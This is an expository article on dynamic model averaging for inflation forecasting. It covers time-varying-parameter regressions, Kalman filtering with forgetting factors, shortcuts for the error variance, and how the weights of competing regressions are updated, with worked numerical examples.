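# Dynamic model averaging with changing sets of predictors in economic forecasting, and the cost of enumerating every subset

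## The forecasting problem: changing coefficients and changing predictors

Dynamic model averaging (DMA) is a method for forecasting a time series when there are many possible predictors and the useful ones change over time. It runs a separate regression for every subset of the predictors, lets each regression's coefficients drift, and averages the forecasts, giving more weight to regressions that have forecast well recently. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler developed it in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (2010) to predict the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill, and economists have since used it to forecast inflation. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires, because p predictors have 2^p subsets and each extra predictor doubles the number of regressions to update at every date.

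US inflation is a good case for seeing why anyone would go to this expense. Many inflation forecasts start from the Phillips curve, a relation in which inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. Forecasters usually add past inflation and then other variables. Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, worked with quarterly data from 1960 to 2008 and fourteen candidates. These included the unemployment rate, the three-month Treasury bill rate, the spread between long and short interest rates, housing starts, money growth and a University of Michigan survey of inflation expectations. With constant coefficients, the forecasting equation is an ordinary predictive regression:

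$$y_t = x_t\beta + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is inflation in quarter t, $x_t$ is a row of numbers available one quarter earlier (an intercept, past inflation and the predictors), $\beta$ holds the coefficients and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. To forecast h quarters ahead, the forecaster can put average inflation over those h quarters on the left and today's predictors on the right. Economists call this a direct forecast.

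### What can go wrong with the regression

The coefficients may change over time. Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World*, review evidence that the correlation between inflation and unemployment shifted substantially in both the United States and Britain after the Second World War. A single $\beta$ fitted to the whole period blends these different relationships. According to NBER's *Inflation Forecasting*, relations involving inflation are particularly unstable, and those that use asset prices or money are more unstable than those that use economic activity. Economists dispute how much of the change lies in the coefficients. Sims and Zha, whose 2006 study Groen and colleagues cite, attributed the changes in US macroeconomic dynamics entirely to the variance of shocks. If that is right, letting the coefficients drift adds estimation error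 with little benefit.

There are also many candidate predictors. Fourteen is a short list. Groen and colleagues used fifteen, plus four lags of inflation, because they kept only series whose unrevised values they could recover. Koop and Korobilis (2018), in *Bayesian dynamic variable selection in high dimensions*, used more than 400. Most candidates may be useless for a given forecast, but the forecaster does not know which. In one exercise in *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026), a method that selected 1.06 predictors on average forecast average inflation two quarters ahead almost as well as one that selected 4.56. Their out-of-sample R² values, which measure the reduction in squared forecast error relative to a benchmark, were 38.7% and 39.9%, respectively.

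Finally, the useful predictor set (the variables in the forecasting regression at a given date) may itself change. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, compared 192 forecasting procedures and found that Phillips curve forecasts succeeded only in episodes. They beat forecasts based on past inflation alone in the late 1990s but lost to them in the middle of that decade. Ashley and Verbrugge (2019), in *Variation in the Phillips Curve Relation across Three Phases*, tie such episodes to phases of the business cycle. Koop and Korobilis (2009) find the same pattern for individual predictors using DMA. The Treasury bill rate predicted next-quarter inflation well in the 1970s and dropped out abruptly around 1980, while survey expectations predicted it poorly early on and became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s. Stock and Watson's results are useful corroboration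 because DMA is built to look for such changes, whereas they found their episodes by tracking the errors of many separate models. Some economists call the short spells in which a predictor works "pockets of predictability."

A remedy for one difficulty need not help with another. Unemployment could matter in every quarter but with a slowly shrinking coefficient, or it could matter only in some quarters, with the same coefficient each time. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) similarly treat high dimensionality and instability as distinct challenges in forecasting generally. In practice, the difficulties interact. When Groen and colleagues assumed constant coefficients and a constant error variance, their procedure favored about 15 or 16 of the 19 regressors. When they allowed breaks in the coefficients, the expected number fell to two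 or three. The extra predictors had apparently been compensating for coefficient changes that the model left out.

### Letting the coefficients drift

A time-varying parameter (TVP) regression gives each date its own coefficients:

$$y_t = x_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

$$\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,W_t)$$

The second line makes the coefficients a random walk, so this quarter's values equal last quarter's plus an unpredictable shock $\eta_t$. The matrix $W_t$ sets the typical size of the shocks. If it is zero, the coefficients never change and the model is an ordinary regression. As *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) emphasizes for a related model, the prior on this variance governs how much the estimates vary over time. The drift a researcher reports therefore depends partly on the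 prior they chose.

The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate such coefficients, one date at a time. It starts each quarter with a mean and a variance for the coefficients, based on data through the previous quarter. It adds $W_t$ to the variance, because the coefficients may have moved, and multiplies the mean coefficients by the current predictors to get a forecast. When the outcome arrives, the filter shifts the mean in the direction that would have reduced the forecast error. The shift is larger when the coefficients were more uncertain and smaller when the error variance $\sigma_t^2$ is high, since the miss may then be only noise. The filter then reduces the variance of the coefficients to reflect the new information. Given $\sigma_t^2$ and $W_t$, these steps take a few lines of matrix algebra and no simulation.

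Putting every candidate into one TVP regression risks overfitting. With fourteen predictors, an intercept and two lags of inflation, the regression has 17 coefficients per quarter. Over the 196 quarters from 1960 to 2008, that makes 3,332 coefficient values to estimate from 196 observations of inflation. The random walk ties neighboring values together, so they are far from independent, but the risk of overfitting is still large. Suppose that inflation jumps because of something outside the regression. The filter responds by changing the coefficients of whichever predictors happened to be far from zero that quarter. The next quarter, those altered coefficients multiply new predictor values, which carries the old noise into the new forecast. Useless predictors do harm in this way because their estimated coefficients are almost never exactly zero.

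Koop and Korobilis (2009) warn about this problem, and the TVP regression with all the predictors forecast poorly in their comparison. However, the later regression forecast inflation well even with more than 400 predictors, helped by a prior that can push irrelevant coefficients toward zero at individual dates.

### Scoring forecasts and averaging over models

Comparing these regressions requires a score for their forecasts. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average squared gap between the outcome $y_t$ and the forecast $\hat y_t$ over N forecast dates:

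$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2$$

Lower forecast errors are better. A fair comparison uses only forecasts that someone could have made at the time, so at each date the researcher estimates the model using only earlier data.

The predictive likelihood, unlike the MSFE, accounts for how uncertain a forecast was. It is the density that model k's forecast assigned to the value that later occurred, written $p_k(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$. Suppose two models both forecast 2% inflation with normal errors, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other 1 point. If inflation turns out to be 3%, both have a squared error of 1, but their predictive likelihoods are about 0.11 and 0.24, so the model with the wider density does better. If inflation is exactly 2%, the predictive likelihoods are about 0.80 and 0.40, and the model with the narrower density does better. In a TVP regression,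 the spread of the density comes from the error variance and from uncertainty about the coefficients, so a regression with many poorly estimated coefficients gives a wider forecast.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses predictive likelihoods to combine models. With K models $M_1,\dots,M_K$, its forecast distribution is

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t})\,\Pr(M_k\mid y_{1:t})$$

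Each weight $\Pr(M_k\mid y_{1:t})$ is proportional to the model's prior probability times the product of its predictive likelihoods up to date t. In *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Steel (2019) argues for averaging because selecting one model ignores the evidence in the others and understates uncertainty. Steel also cautions that the weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, even in large samples.

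As Raftery and colleagues describe it, standard BMA assumes that the correct model is fixed but unknown. This assumption is a problem for forecasting inflation because it makes a successful forecast in 1965 count as much toward a model's current weight as one last quarter.

### Why a fixed inclusion indicator falls short

Groen and colleagues went part of the way by combining BMA with changing coefficients. In simplified form, their regression is

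$$y_t = \beta_{0t} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} s_j\,\beta_{jt}\,x_{jt} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad s_j\in\{0,1\}$$

The indicator $s_j$ has no date subscript, so predictor j is in the regression either in every quarter of the sample ($s_j=1$) or in none ($s_j=0$). Neither setting fits the Treasury bill rate as described above, useful in the 1970s but not afterward.

In this case, a drifting coefficient can move close to zero, but under a random walk it does not stay there, because each quarter brings another shock. It also tends to get there gradually, whereas Koop and Korobilis (2009) found inclusion probabilities that went from near zero to near one, or back, within a quarter or two. In Groen and colleagues' main specification, coefficients change only at occasional breaks, so they could jump near zero and remain there. Even then, the predictor would stay in the regression, and its remaining estimation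 error would stay in the forecast. Refitting each quarter lets the estimated inclusion probabilities change between forecasts, but each refit still estimates whether a predictor belongs in the model for the whole sample.

### Counting the models

The obvious generalization is to let the indicator vary over time, as $s_{jt}$. There are then 2^p possible models at each date, and allowing any model at each of T dates gives 2^(pT) possible sequences of models. For the fourteen predictors and 196 quarters of the inflation example, the number of sequences has 827 digits.

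Most of these sequences are implausible, since the best predictor set probably does not change completely every three months. A Markov-switching model expresses this idea with a transition matrix of probabilities for moving from one model to another. Take p = 3, with the unemployment rate (U), the Treasury bill rate (R) and survey expectations (E) as candidates. The eight models, in order, are the one with no predictor, then U, R, E, UR, UE, RE and URE. If $L_t$ is the number of the model that applies at date t, the matrix is

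$$P=\begin{pmatrix}p_{11}&p_{12}&\cdots&p_{18}\\ p_{21}&p_{22}&\cdots&p_{28}\\ \vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ p_{81}&p_{82}&\cdots&p_{88}\end{pmatrix},\qquad p_{ij}=\Pr(L_t=j\mid L_{t-1}=i)$$

The entry $p_{34}$, for example, is the probability that the regression with only the bill rate gives way to the one with only survey expectations. Each row sums to one, which leaves 56 free probabilities among the 64 entries. That is already a lot to learn from quarterly data, and it grows quickly:

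| Candidates (p) | Models at one date | Entries in the transition matrix | Model sequences over 196 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | about 10^177 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 268,435,456 | about 10^826 |

An ordinary computer can store the larger matrix, which takes about two gigabytes, but the data are far too few to estimate it without strong restrictions. Even if we could observe the correct model in every quarter, 196 quarters would contain only 195 transitions, so nearly all of the 268 million entries would correspond to transitions we never observed.

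Even if P were known, the distribution of the coefficients at date t would depend on which models applied earlier, so an exact calculation has to keep one term for each possible history, or K^t terms by date t. Koop and Korobilis (2009) discuss a well-known approximation by Kim (1994) that reduces the work to K² runs of the Kalman filter. With K = 16,384, that is again 268 million runs, and the method still needs P as an input. DMA needs only K runs and replaces P with a simple rule that discounts old evidence about the models.

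### Why simulation is slow here

Bayesian models without exact formulas are usually estimated by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior distribution (the distribution of the unknowns given the data) with a long sequence of dependent random draws. The Gibbs sampler, a common version, draws one block of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their latest values. Groen and colleagues cycle through seven blocks, among them the inclusion indicators, the break dates, the coefficients and the error variances. For most specifications they ran 24,000 cycles and discarded the first 4,000, which may still reflect the starting values. The version with random-walk coefficients needed 44,000 cycles.

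One such run is manageable, but forecasters normally refit their models as data arrive, as in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which makes a new estimate at each forecast date from all the data so far. With a standard sampler, each refit requires a new chain. Testing the random-walk version on every quarter from 1970 to 2008 would take 156 chains and nearly seven million cycles for one inflation measure at one horizon. This is slow but possible with 19 regressors, since Groen and colleagues carried out a real-time evaluation with their models. For high-dimensional TVP regressions, however, Koop and Korobilis (2018) call repeated sampling computationally prohibitive.

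### Notation

Let p be the number of candidate predictors, K the number of models and T the number of dates. The intercept and the lags of inflation appear in every model and do not count toward p, so enumerating every subset gives K = 2^p. Three numbers between zero and one control how quickly old information loses influence: λ for the coefficients, α for the model probabilities and δ for the error variance.

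The symbols used here have other meanings in the original papers. For instance, p is the number of inflation lags in Koop and Korobilis (2009).

| Symbol | Meaning here | Raftery and colleagues | Koop and Korobilis (2009) | Groen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | p | no single symbol | m | k, including lags |
| λ | coefficient forgetting factor | same | same | prior inclusion probability |
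| δ | discount factor for the error variance | shock to the coefficients | not used | inclusion indicator |
| Q | not used | transition matrix | variance of coefficient shocks | variance of coefficient breaks |

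## Updating one regression by discounting old information

DMA updates every regression with the same modified Kalman filter. A forgetting factor, λ, replaces the variance of the coefficient shocks, which the forecaster would otherwise have to estimate.

### One period of the filter

Suppose that, given the data through quarter t−1, the coefficients have mean $m_{t-1}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_{t-1}$. The filter first allows for drift between the two quarters:

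$$R_t=\Sigma_{t-1}+W_t$$

The mean stays at $m_{t-1}$, so the forecast and its variance are:

$$\hat y_t=x_tm_{t-1},\qquad q_t=x_tR_tx_t'+\sigma_t^2$$

When the outcome arrives, the filter updates the mean and covariance:

$$e_t=y_t-\hat y_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{R_tx_t'}{q_t}$$

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+g_te_t,\qquad \Sigma_t=R_t-g_tx_tR_t$$

The vector $g_t$ is the Kalman gain. It holds the change in each coefficient per percentage point of forecast error.

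Suppose a regression forecasts inflation from one predictor, with no intercept. The coefficient has mean 0.50 and variance 0.038, the drift variance is 0.002, the error variance is 0.84 and the predictor currently equals 2. Then $R_t$ is 0.040, the forecast is 1.0% and the forecast variance is 4 × 0.040 + 0.84 = 1.00, so the gain is 0.08. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the error of 1.5 points raises the coefficient's mean by 0.12, to 0.62, and the coefficient's variance falls from 0.040 to 0.0336.

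These steps need values for $\sigma_t^2$ and $W_t$, and $W_t$ is harder to specify. With the 17 coefficients of the inflation example, it has 153 distinct entries, even if it is constant over time. Nobody observes the coefficients, so the data provide only indirect evidence about how far they move. According to the Durham University lecture notes *Discounting*, different choices of $W_t$ can also describe the same data equally well when there are two or more coefficients. For example, if two predictors both equal 1, a shock that raises one coefficient and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the forecast unchanged.

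The usual Bayesian approach gives $W_t$ a prior and estimates it by MCMC, which is slow for the reasons given earlier. Forecasters can also estimate $W_t$ sequentially, but Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, call this computationally prohibitive for DMA.

### Replacing the drift variance with λ

Raftery and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the first step of the filter with

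$$R_t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_{t-1},\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

Setting this equal to $\Sigma_{t-1}+W_t$ shows which drift variance the rule implies:

$$W_t=\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)\Sigma_{t-1}$$

At λ = 1 the coefficients do not drift. At λ = 0.95 every coefficient's variance grows by 5.3% before each forecast, as in the example above, where 0.038/0.95 = 0.040. The working-paper version of Koop and Korobilis (2009), issued in 2011, prints the bracket with its sign reversed, which would make the variances negative.

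With this choice of $W_t$, the model is still a proper TVP regression, and the filter's formulas are exact for it when the error variance is known. The forecaster can no longer choose $W_t$ freely or learn it from the data but, as Koop and Korobilis (2009) stress, doesn't need to simulate anything once $\sigma_t^2$ is available. The covariance update does not involve $y_t$, so with a known error variance the forecaster could compute the whole sequence of $W_t$ from the predictors alone.

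The technique is much older than DMA. Raftery and colleagues trace it to a 1964 engineering paper by Fagin and a 1970 textbook on filtering by Jazwinski (spelled "Jazwinsky" in the DMA papers). Economists had adopted it by 1984, when Doan, Litterman and Sims used it to fit systems of equations with drifting coefficients on the computers of the time. In statistics, West and Harrison's *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1989) made it part of a general approach to forecasting. They call it "discounting," and much of the later work on changing error variances builds on their treatment.

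### How quickly old data lose weight

The inverse of the covariance matrix measures how much information the filter has about the coefficients. Rewriting the update in terms of this inverse shows what λ does to past data:

$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\lambda\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}+\frac{x_t'x_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Each quarter the filter keeps a fraction λ of its old information and adds the new observation in full. Substituting the same equation for $\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}$, then for $\Sigma_{t-2}^{-1}$ and so on, gives

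$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\lambda^t\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\lambda^i\,\frac{x_{t-i}'x_{t-i}}{\sigma_{t-i}^2}$$

An observation $i$ quarters old therefore has weight $\lambda^i$, and the prior fades at the same rate. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, derive the same recursion without a random walk. They fit a single coefficient vector by least squares and give each squared error the same weight $\lambda^i$. A forecaster can therefore view the method either as a model of drifting coefficients or as an ordinary regression that gives old data less weight.

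The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1−λ). This sum is the effective window, the number of observations with weight 1 that would give the same total.

| λ | Growth in coefficient variance per quarter | Weight on a five-year-old observation | Effective window | Age at which weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 82% | 100 quarters | 69 quarters |
| 0.98 | 2.0% | 67% | 50 quarters | 34 quarters |
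| 0.95 | 5.3% | 36% | 20 quarters | 14 quarters |

The comparison with a window is loose because old data never drop out completely. In a long sample with λ = 0.95, about 36% of the total weight falls on observations more than 20 quarters old. In a short sample, the total weight is also below its limit. With λ = 0.99, the weights add up to 86 after all 196 quarters of the inflation data, compared with a limit of 100.

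The same λ can give very different effective windows in different applications. Raftery and colleagues used 0.99 with a measurement every four centimeters, so their window covered about four meters of a strip roughly 750 meters long. Koop and Korobilis (2009) kept 0.99 as their benchmark for quarterly inflation, which gives a window of 25 years, about half of their sample. They also considered 0.95 to allow for rapid change. Later DMA studies choose λ from the data, often together with the model weights.

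In a forecast k periods ahead, dividing the coefficient variance by λ once per period multiplies it by $1/\lambda^k$, while a random walk with constant shock variance $W$ adds the same amount each period. At λ = 0.95, the variance grows by 51% over eight quarters under the first rule and by 42% under the second. *Discounting* recommends the second rule, with $W$ held at its one-step value. The choice affects the width of the forecast density but not the point forecast.

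### Exponential smoothing as a special case

In a regression with only an intercept, $x_t=1$ and the coefficient is the current level of inflation. With a known, constant error variance σ², the information equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{\Sigma_t}=\frac{\lambda}{\Sigma_{t-1}}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

For λ below 1, the variance settles where $\Sigma_t=\Sigma_{t-1}$, which gives $\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\sigma^2$. The gain equals $\Sigma_t/\sigma^2$ in this case, so it settles at 1−λ. The update is then

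$$m_t=\lambda m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)y_t$$

This is exponential smoothing, in which each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the latest observation. If the estimated level is 2% and inflation comes in at 4%, the estimate rises to 2.1% at λ = 0.95 and to 2.02% at λ = 0.99. The estimate responds more strongly to new data early in the sample. Starting from a very vague prior at λ = 0.95, the weight on the latest observation is 1 in the first quarter, 0.51 in the second and 0.08 in the twentieth, and it eventually approaches 0.05.

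Statisticians noticed the link between smoothing and Bayesian updating early. In *Models of the Human Forecasting Behavior*, Matsuda and Sekiguchi (1971) observed that exponential smoothing seemed to lack a persuasive structural basis and turned to Bayesian methods to explain its coefficient.

Here, once the gain has settled, the discounting shortcut implies a constant drift variance of $(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2/\lambda$ and gives the same forecasts as a conventional random-walk model with that variance. At λ = 0.95, the quarterly shock to the level has a standard deviation about 5% as large as that of the noise. These small shocks accumulate, so a λ close to 1 can still allow noticeable drift. Over 20 years, the standard deviation of their sum reaches 46% of the noise's.

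### Two shortcuts for the error variance

The filter still requires a value for $\sigma_t^2$. Raftery and colleagues treated it as constant and estimated it from past squared forecast errors, after subtracting the part due to uncertain coefficients. A constant variance suits inflation poorly because the size of inflation shocks has changed over time.

Koop and Korobilis (2009) used an exponentially weighted moving average instead:

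$$\hat\sigma_{t+1}^2=\kappa\hat\sigma_t^2+(1-\kappa)(y_t-x_tm_t)^2$$

They set the decay factor κ to 0.98, which gives an effective window of 50 quarters. RiskMetrics, the finance guide they followed, recommends 0.97 for monthly data and 0.94 for daily data. The 2011 working paper also writes the estimate as a sum over past quarters, but the recursion above is the version to use because the sum has two errors. It contains a square root, which would produce a standard deviation instead of the variance the filter needs, and it gives the oldest quarter the most weight.

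Even the recursion has a small bias, because it uses the residual that remains after the coefficients have adjusted to $y_t$, which is smaller than the forecast error. In the worked example, the forecast error was 1.5 points and the remaining residual is 2.5 − 2 × 0.62 = 1.26. On average, the squared residual equals the true variance times $\sigma_t^2/q_t$, which is 84% of the true variance in that example. The shortfall is larger in regressions whose coefficients are poorly estimated.

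The moving average is still used. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) combines it with the λ recursion in a set of exchange-rate models, explicitly to avoid simulation. These models all have λ = 1, so only the variances change over time.

The other shortcut keeps a full distribution for the error variance. It works with the precision, $\phi_t=1/\sigma_t^2$, and gives it a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b and whose variance is a/b². The Gamma distribution is conjugate to normal errors, meaning that after a new observation the precision again has a Gamma distribution. An ordinary volatility model would break this pattern. Koop and Korobilis (2018), following West and Harrison, preserve it by multiplying both parameters by δ between quarters:

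$$\phi_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1}\sim\text{Gamma}(a_{t-1},b_{t-1})\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\phi_t\mid y_{1:t-1}\sim\text{Gamma}(\delta a_{t-1},\delta b_{t-1})$$

The mean stays the same, since δ cancels, and the variance grows by 1/δ, just as the coefficient variance grows by 1/λ. The new observation then updates both parameters:

$$a_t=\delta a_{t-1}+\tfrac12,\qquad b_t=\delta b_{t-1}+\tfrac12\left[(y_t-x_tm_t)^2+x_t\Sigma_tx_t'\right]$$

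The last term reflects the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients and makes up exactly for the shortfall in the squared residual. Koop and Korobilis use this update in their variational Bayes algorithm, with full-sample estimates in place of $m_t$ and $\Sigma_t$.

Each observation adds ½ to a, so 2a is the number of observations behind the variance estimate. Setting $a_t=a_{t-1}$ gives a = 1/[2(1−δ)]. At δ = 0.8 this is 2.5, or five observations, which is little more than a year of quarterly data. The standard deviation of the precision is then 63% of its mean, so the variance estimate is imprecise. Koop and Korobilis (2018) chose 0.8 because they expected abrupt changes in macroeconomic variances, especially in recessions. They advise against lower values, which make the variance estimates very noisy.

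Once a has settled, b/a follows a moving average with κ = δ, so the two shortcuts behave similarly when their rates are equal. But these two applications used very different rates. If the squared error, adjusted for coefficient uncertainty, is nine times the current variance, the variance estimate rises by 16% with κ = 0.98 and by 160% with δ = 0.8.

The Gamma version also accounts for uncertainty about the variance. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (Catania and Nonejad, 2016) applies the same idea in its DMA software. The resulting forecast has a Student-t density, whose tails are fatter than a normal density's, so an occasional large error lowers a model's predictive likelihood less. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) discounts coefficients and error variance together in this way to combine inflation forecasts from surveys, but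 within an MCMC sampler, where discounting handles only part of the estimation.

### One λ for every coefficient

The λ rule makes the assumed drift in the coefficients proportional to the current uncertainty about them. As Yusupova and colleagues point out, this implies that the coefficients move a lot when they are hard to estimate. Nothing in economics implies such a link. The slope of the Phillips curve could be hard to estimate because unemployment has barely moved, even if the slope itself is stable.

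The rule also restricts how drift varies across coefficients. If the predictors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and stable variances, then by the same argument as for the intercept, the drift variance of coefficient j settles near $(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2/(\lambda v_j)$, where $v_j$ is the variance of predictor j. After all predictors are rescaled to the same variance, every coefficient has the same drift variance. A regression with a stable effect of unemployment and a quickly changing effect of money growth does not fit this pattern.

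*Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (2026) estimates a separate drift variance for each coefficient, using an iterative algorithm instead of MCMC. In one simulated dataset with six coefficients, the true drift variances ranged from 0 to 0.5. The preferred version of the method correctly found no drift in the two constant coefficients and estimated the largest variance at 0.63, but it missed the drift in a coefficient whose true variance was 0.01. Separate variances are much more flexible than λ, but slow drift can be hard to detect even with a model designed to detect it.

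A compromise is to give each block of coefficients its own factor. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) uses this method, West and Harrison's component discounting. Uncertainty in block j grows by 100(1−λ_j)/λ_j percent per period. Correlations within a block stay the same, while those between blocks shrink. The R package *exdqlm* (2026) offers the same option for quantile models and suggests choosing the factors by forecast scores. The method is difficult to use in DMA because there are so many combinations of factors: three possible values for each of 17 coefficients make about 129 million settings for the largest regression alone.

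### When a predictor carries no information

Discounting works well when new data replace the information that the filter discards. Suppose a predictor equals zero for 40 quarters. The data from those quarters contain no information about its coefficient, but the filter still divides the coefficient's variance by λ each quarter. At λ = 0.95, the variance grows by a factor of $(1/0.95)^{40}$, or 7.8. A random walk whose shock variance stayed at its first-quarter value would raise it only 3.1-fold. After 80 quarters the factors are 61 and 5.2, because the increases from discounting compound. At λ = 0.99, the variance grows only 1.5-fold in 40 quarters.

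When the predictor starts moving again, a single unusual quarter could change the coefficient drastically. In the worked example, 40 quarters without movement would raise the coefficient's variance from 0.0336 to 0.26. If the predictor then returned to 2, the coefficient would move by 0.28 for each point of forecast error, compared with 0.08 before.

Few economic predictors are exactly zero for ten years, but a predictor that stays constant causes a similar problem. The regression can then estimate the combined effect of the predictor and the intercept, but not their separate effects. Goel and colleagues simulate a case like this with two regressors that vary for 2,500 periods and then both stay at 1. With λ = 0.9, the information about one combination of the coefficients shrinks toward zero, so the variance of that combination grows without limit. The three-month Treasury bill rate, which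 stayed close to zero from 2009 to 2015, is a natural example in inflation forecasting.

Engineers call this growth covariance windup. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, explain that it occurs when the filter forgets equally in all directions while new data arrive in only some of them. They discount only the part of the old information that the latest observation helps to replace, which keeps the variances bounded even if some predictors never move. Other remedies include resetting the covariance matrix from time to time and changing λ as the data become more or less informative.

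Raftery and colleagues recognized a related danger in the rolling mill, where automatic control can make the inputs highly correlated. They tried a method by Kulhavý and Zarrop that reintroduces the prior at every step, but their results did not change. Because their process was measured frequently and its inputs changed constantly, this is weak evidence that the danger is negligible for a quarterly predictor that stays flat for years.

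### What an explicit volatility model adds

A stochastic-volatility model treats the logarithm of the error variance as a process with its own random shocks. It estimates the typical size of those shocks, so the data determine how quickly volatility changes, and it carries the uncertainty about volatility into the forecasts. With the moving average, the user instead fixes κ in advance, and the filter treats the estimated variance as known. The Gamma update allows for uncertainty about the variance, but the user still sets the size of the shocks by choosing δ. Koop and Korobilis (2018) note that this update is equivalent to a model in which random shocks multiply the precision each period.

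Koop and Korobilis have defended both shortcuts. In preliminary work for the 2009 study, they compared the moving average with volatility estimates from Stock and Watson's well-known inflation model, which requires MCMC, and found very similar patterns, though they give no numerical comparison. This similarity supports using the shortcut to track the broad rise and fall of volatility, but two models can agree on that and still assign different probabilities to extreme outcomes.

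They later argue that macroeconomic forecasters want to predict inflation and have little interest in its volatility. They cite work by Clark and Ravazzolo in which all the models with changing variances beat those with constant variances and differed little from one another. Those models were autoregressions, in which a variable depends on past values of itself or of a few other series. The evidence is less direct for regressions with many drifting coefficients, where the filter can treat a large error as either a change in the coefficients or a burst of noise.

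Catania and Nonejad found this ambiguity in small models, mostly with simulated data. Different pairs of λ and δ could produce the same amount of coefficient drift, since a variance that adapts quickly absorbs movements that would otherwise be attributed to the coefficients. They recommend keeping δ above 0.96 if it is set below 1, whereas Koop and Korobilis chose 0.8. (Catania and Nonejad's paper writes δ for the coefficient factor and β for the variance factor.) A forecaster who uses 0.8 should therefore be cautious about treating the estimated coefficients as evidence of how stable an economic relationship is.

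Explicit volatility models have also become easier to update. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) develops a sampler for systems of many variables that produces a one-step forecast density at every date in a single run, without a new MCMC chain each quarter. The sampler tracks many simulated values of the parameters and volatilities at once, and still uses MCMC steps to refresh them. This is practical for one large model, but DMA with fourteen predictors would need a similar run for each of 16,384 regressions.

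## Updating the weights of competing regressions

DMA forecasts by combining K regressions. It bases each regression's weight on its predictive likelihoods, as BMA does, but uses the model forgetting factor, α, to discount old forecasts.

### The weight recursion

Let $\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}$ be the weight of regression k given the data through quarter t−1. All regressions usually start with a weight of 1/K. Before forecasting quarter t, Raftery and colleagues raise each weight to the power α and divide by the total:

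$$\pi_{t|t-1,k}=\frac{\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}^{\alpha}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_{t-1|t-1,l}^{\alpha}}$$

When α is below one, this step flattens the weights. At α = 0.95, for example, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.89 and 0.11. The DMA forecast is the average of the individual forecasts with the flattened weights:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{t|t-1,k}\,\hat y_t^{(k)}$$

When the outcome arrives, DMA multiplies each weight by the regression's predictive likelihood, which gives a product $u_{t,k}$, and divides by the total again:

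$$u_{t,k}=p_k(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})\,\pi_{t|t-1,k},\qquad \pi_{t|t,k}=\frac{u_{t,k}}{u_{t,1}+\dots+u_{t,K}}$$

This last step is Bayes' rule, which BMA also uses. DMA adds only the flattening, which replaces the transition matrix P. With P, the forecast weight of regression k would be $\sum_l \pi_{t-1|t-1,l}\,p_{lk}$, so the forecaster would need every entry of the matrix, whereas flattening requires only one number. Flattening allows the model to change but does not specify which model tends to follow which.

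### An example with two predictors

Two candidate predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, give four regressions. The table follows their weights through one quarter with α = 0.95.

| Predictors | Old weight | Flattened weight | Predictive likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.393 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $x_1$ | 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

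The predictive likelihoods cause nearly all of the change in the weights. Without forgetting (α = 1), the new weights would be 0.21, 0.46, 0.21 and 0.13, so forgetting has little effect in a single quarter with so few models, though its effect builds up over many quarters.

Dynamic model selection (DMS) forecasts with only the regression with the highest flattened weight. In this quarter it uses the regression without predictors, which gave the outcome a density of 0.10. The DMA mixture gave it a density of 0.196, the weighted average of the four regressions' densities. DMS switches to the regression with $x_1$ in the next quarter. Switching all at once can help when the best model changes suddenly, but Koop and Korobilis (2009) suspect that policymakers would dislike a forecasting model that keeps changing and would prefer DMA's gradual reweighting.

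The posterior inclusion probability of a predictor is the total weight of the regressions that contain it. For $x_1$ it is 0.46 + 0.13 = 0.59, up from 0.40 before the update, and for $x_2$ it is 0.34. The sum of these probabilities, 0.93, is the expected number of predictors. For one-quarter forecasts in the inflation data, which had fourteen candidate predictors, the expected number stayed between zero and three at almost every date.

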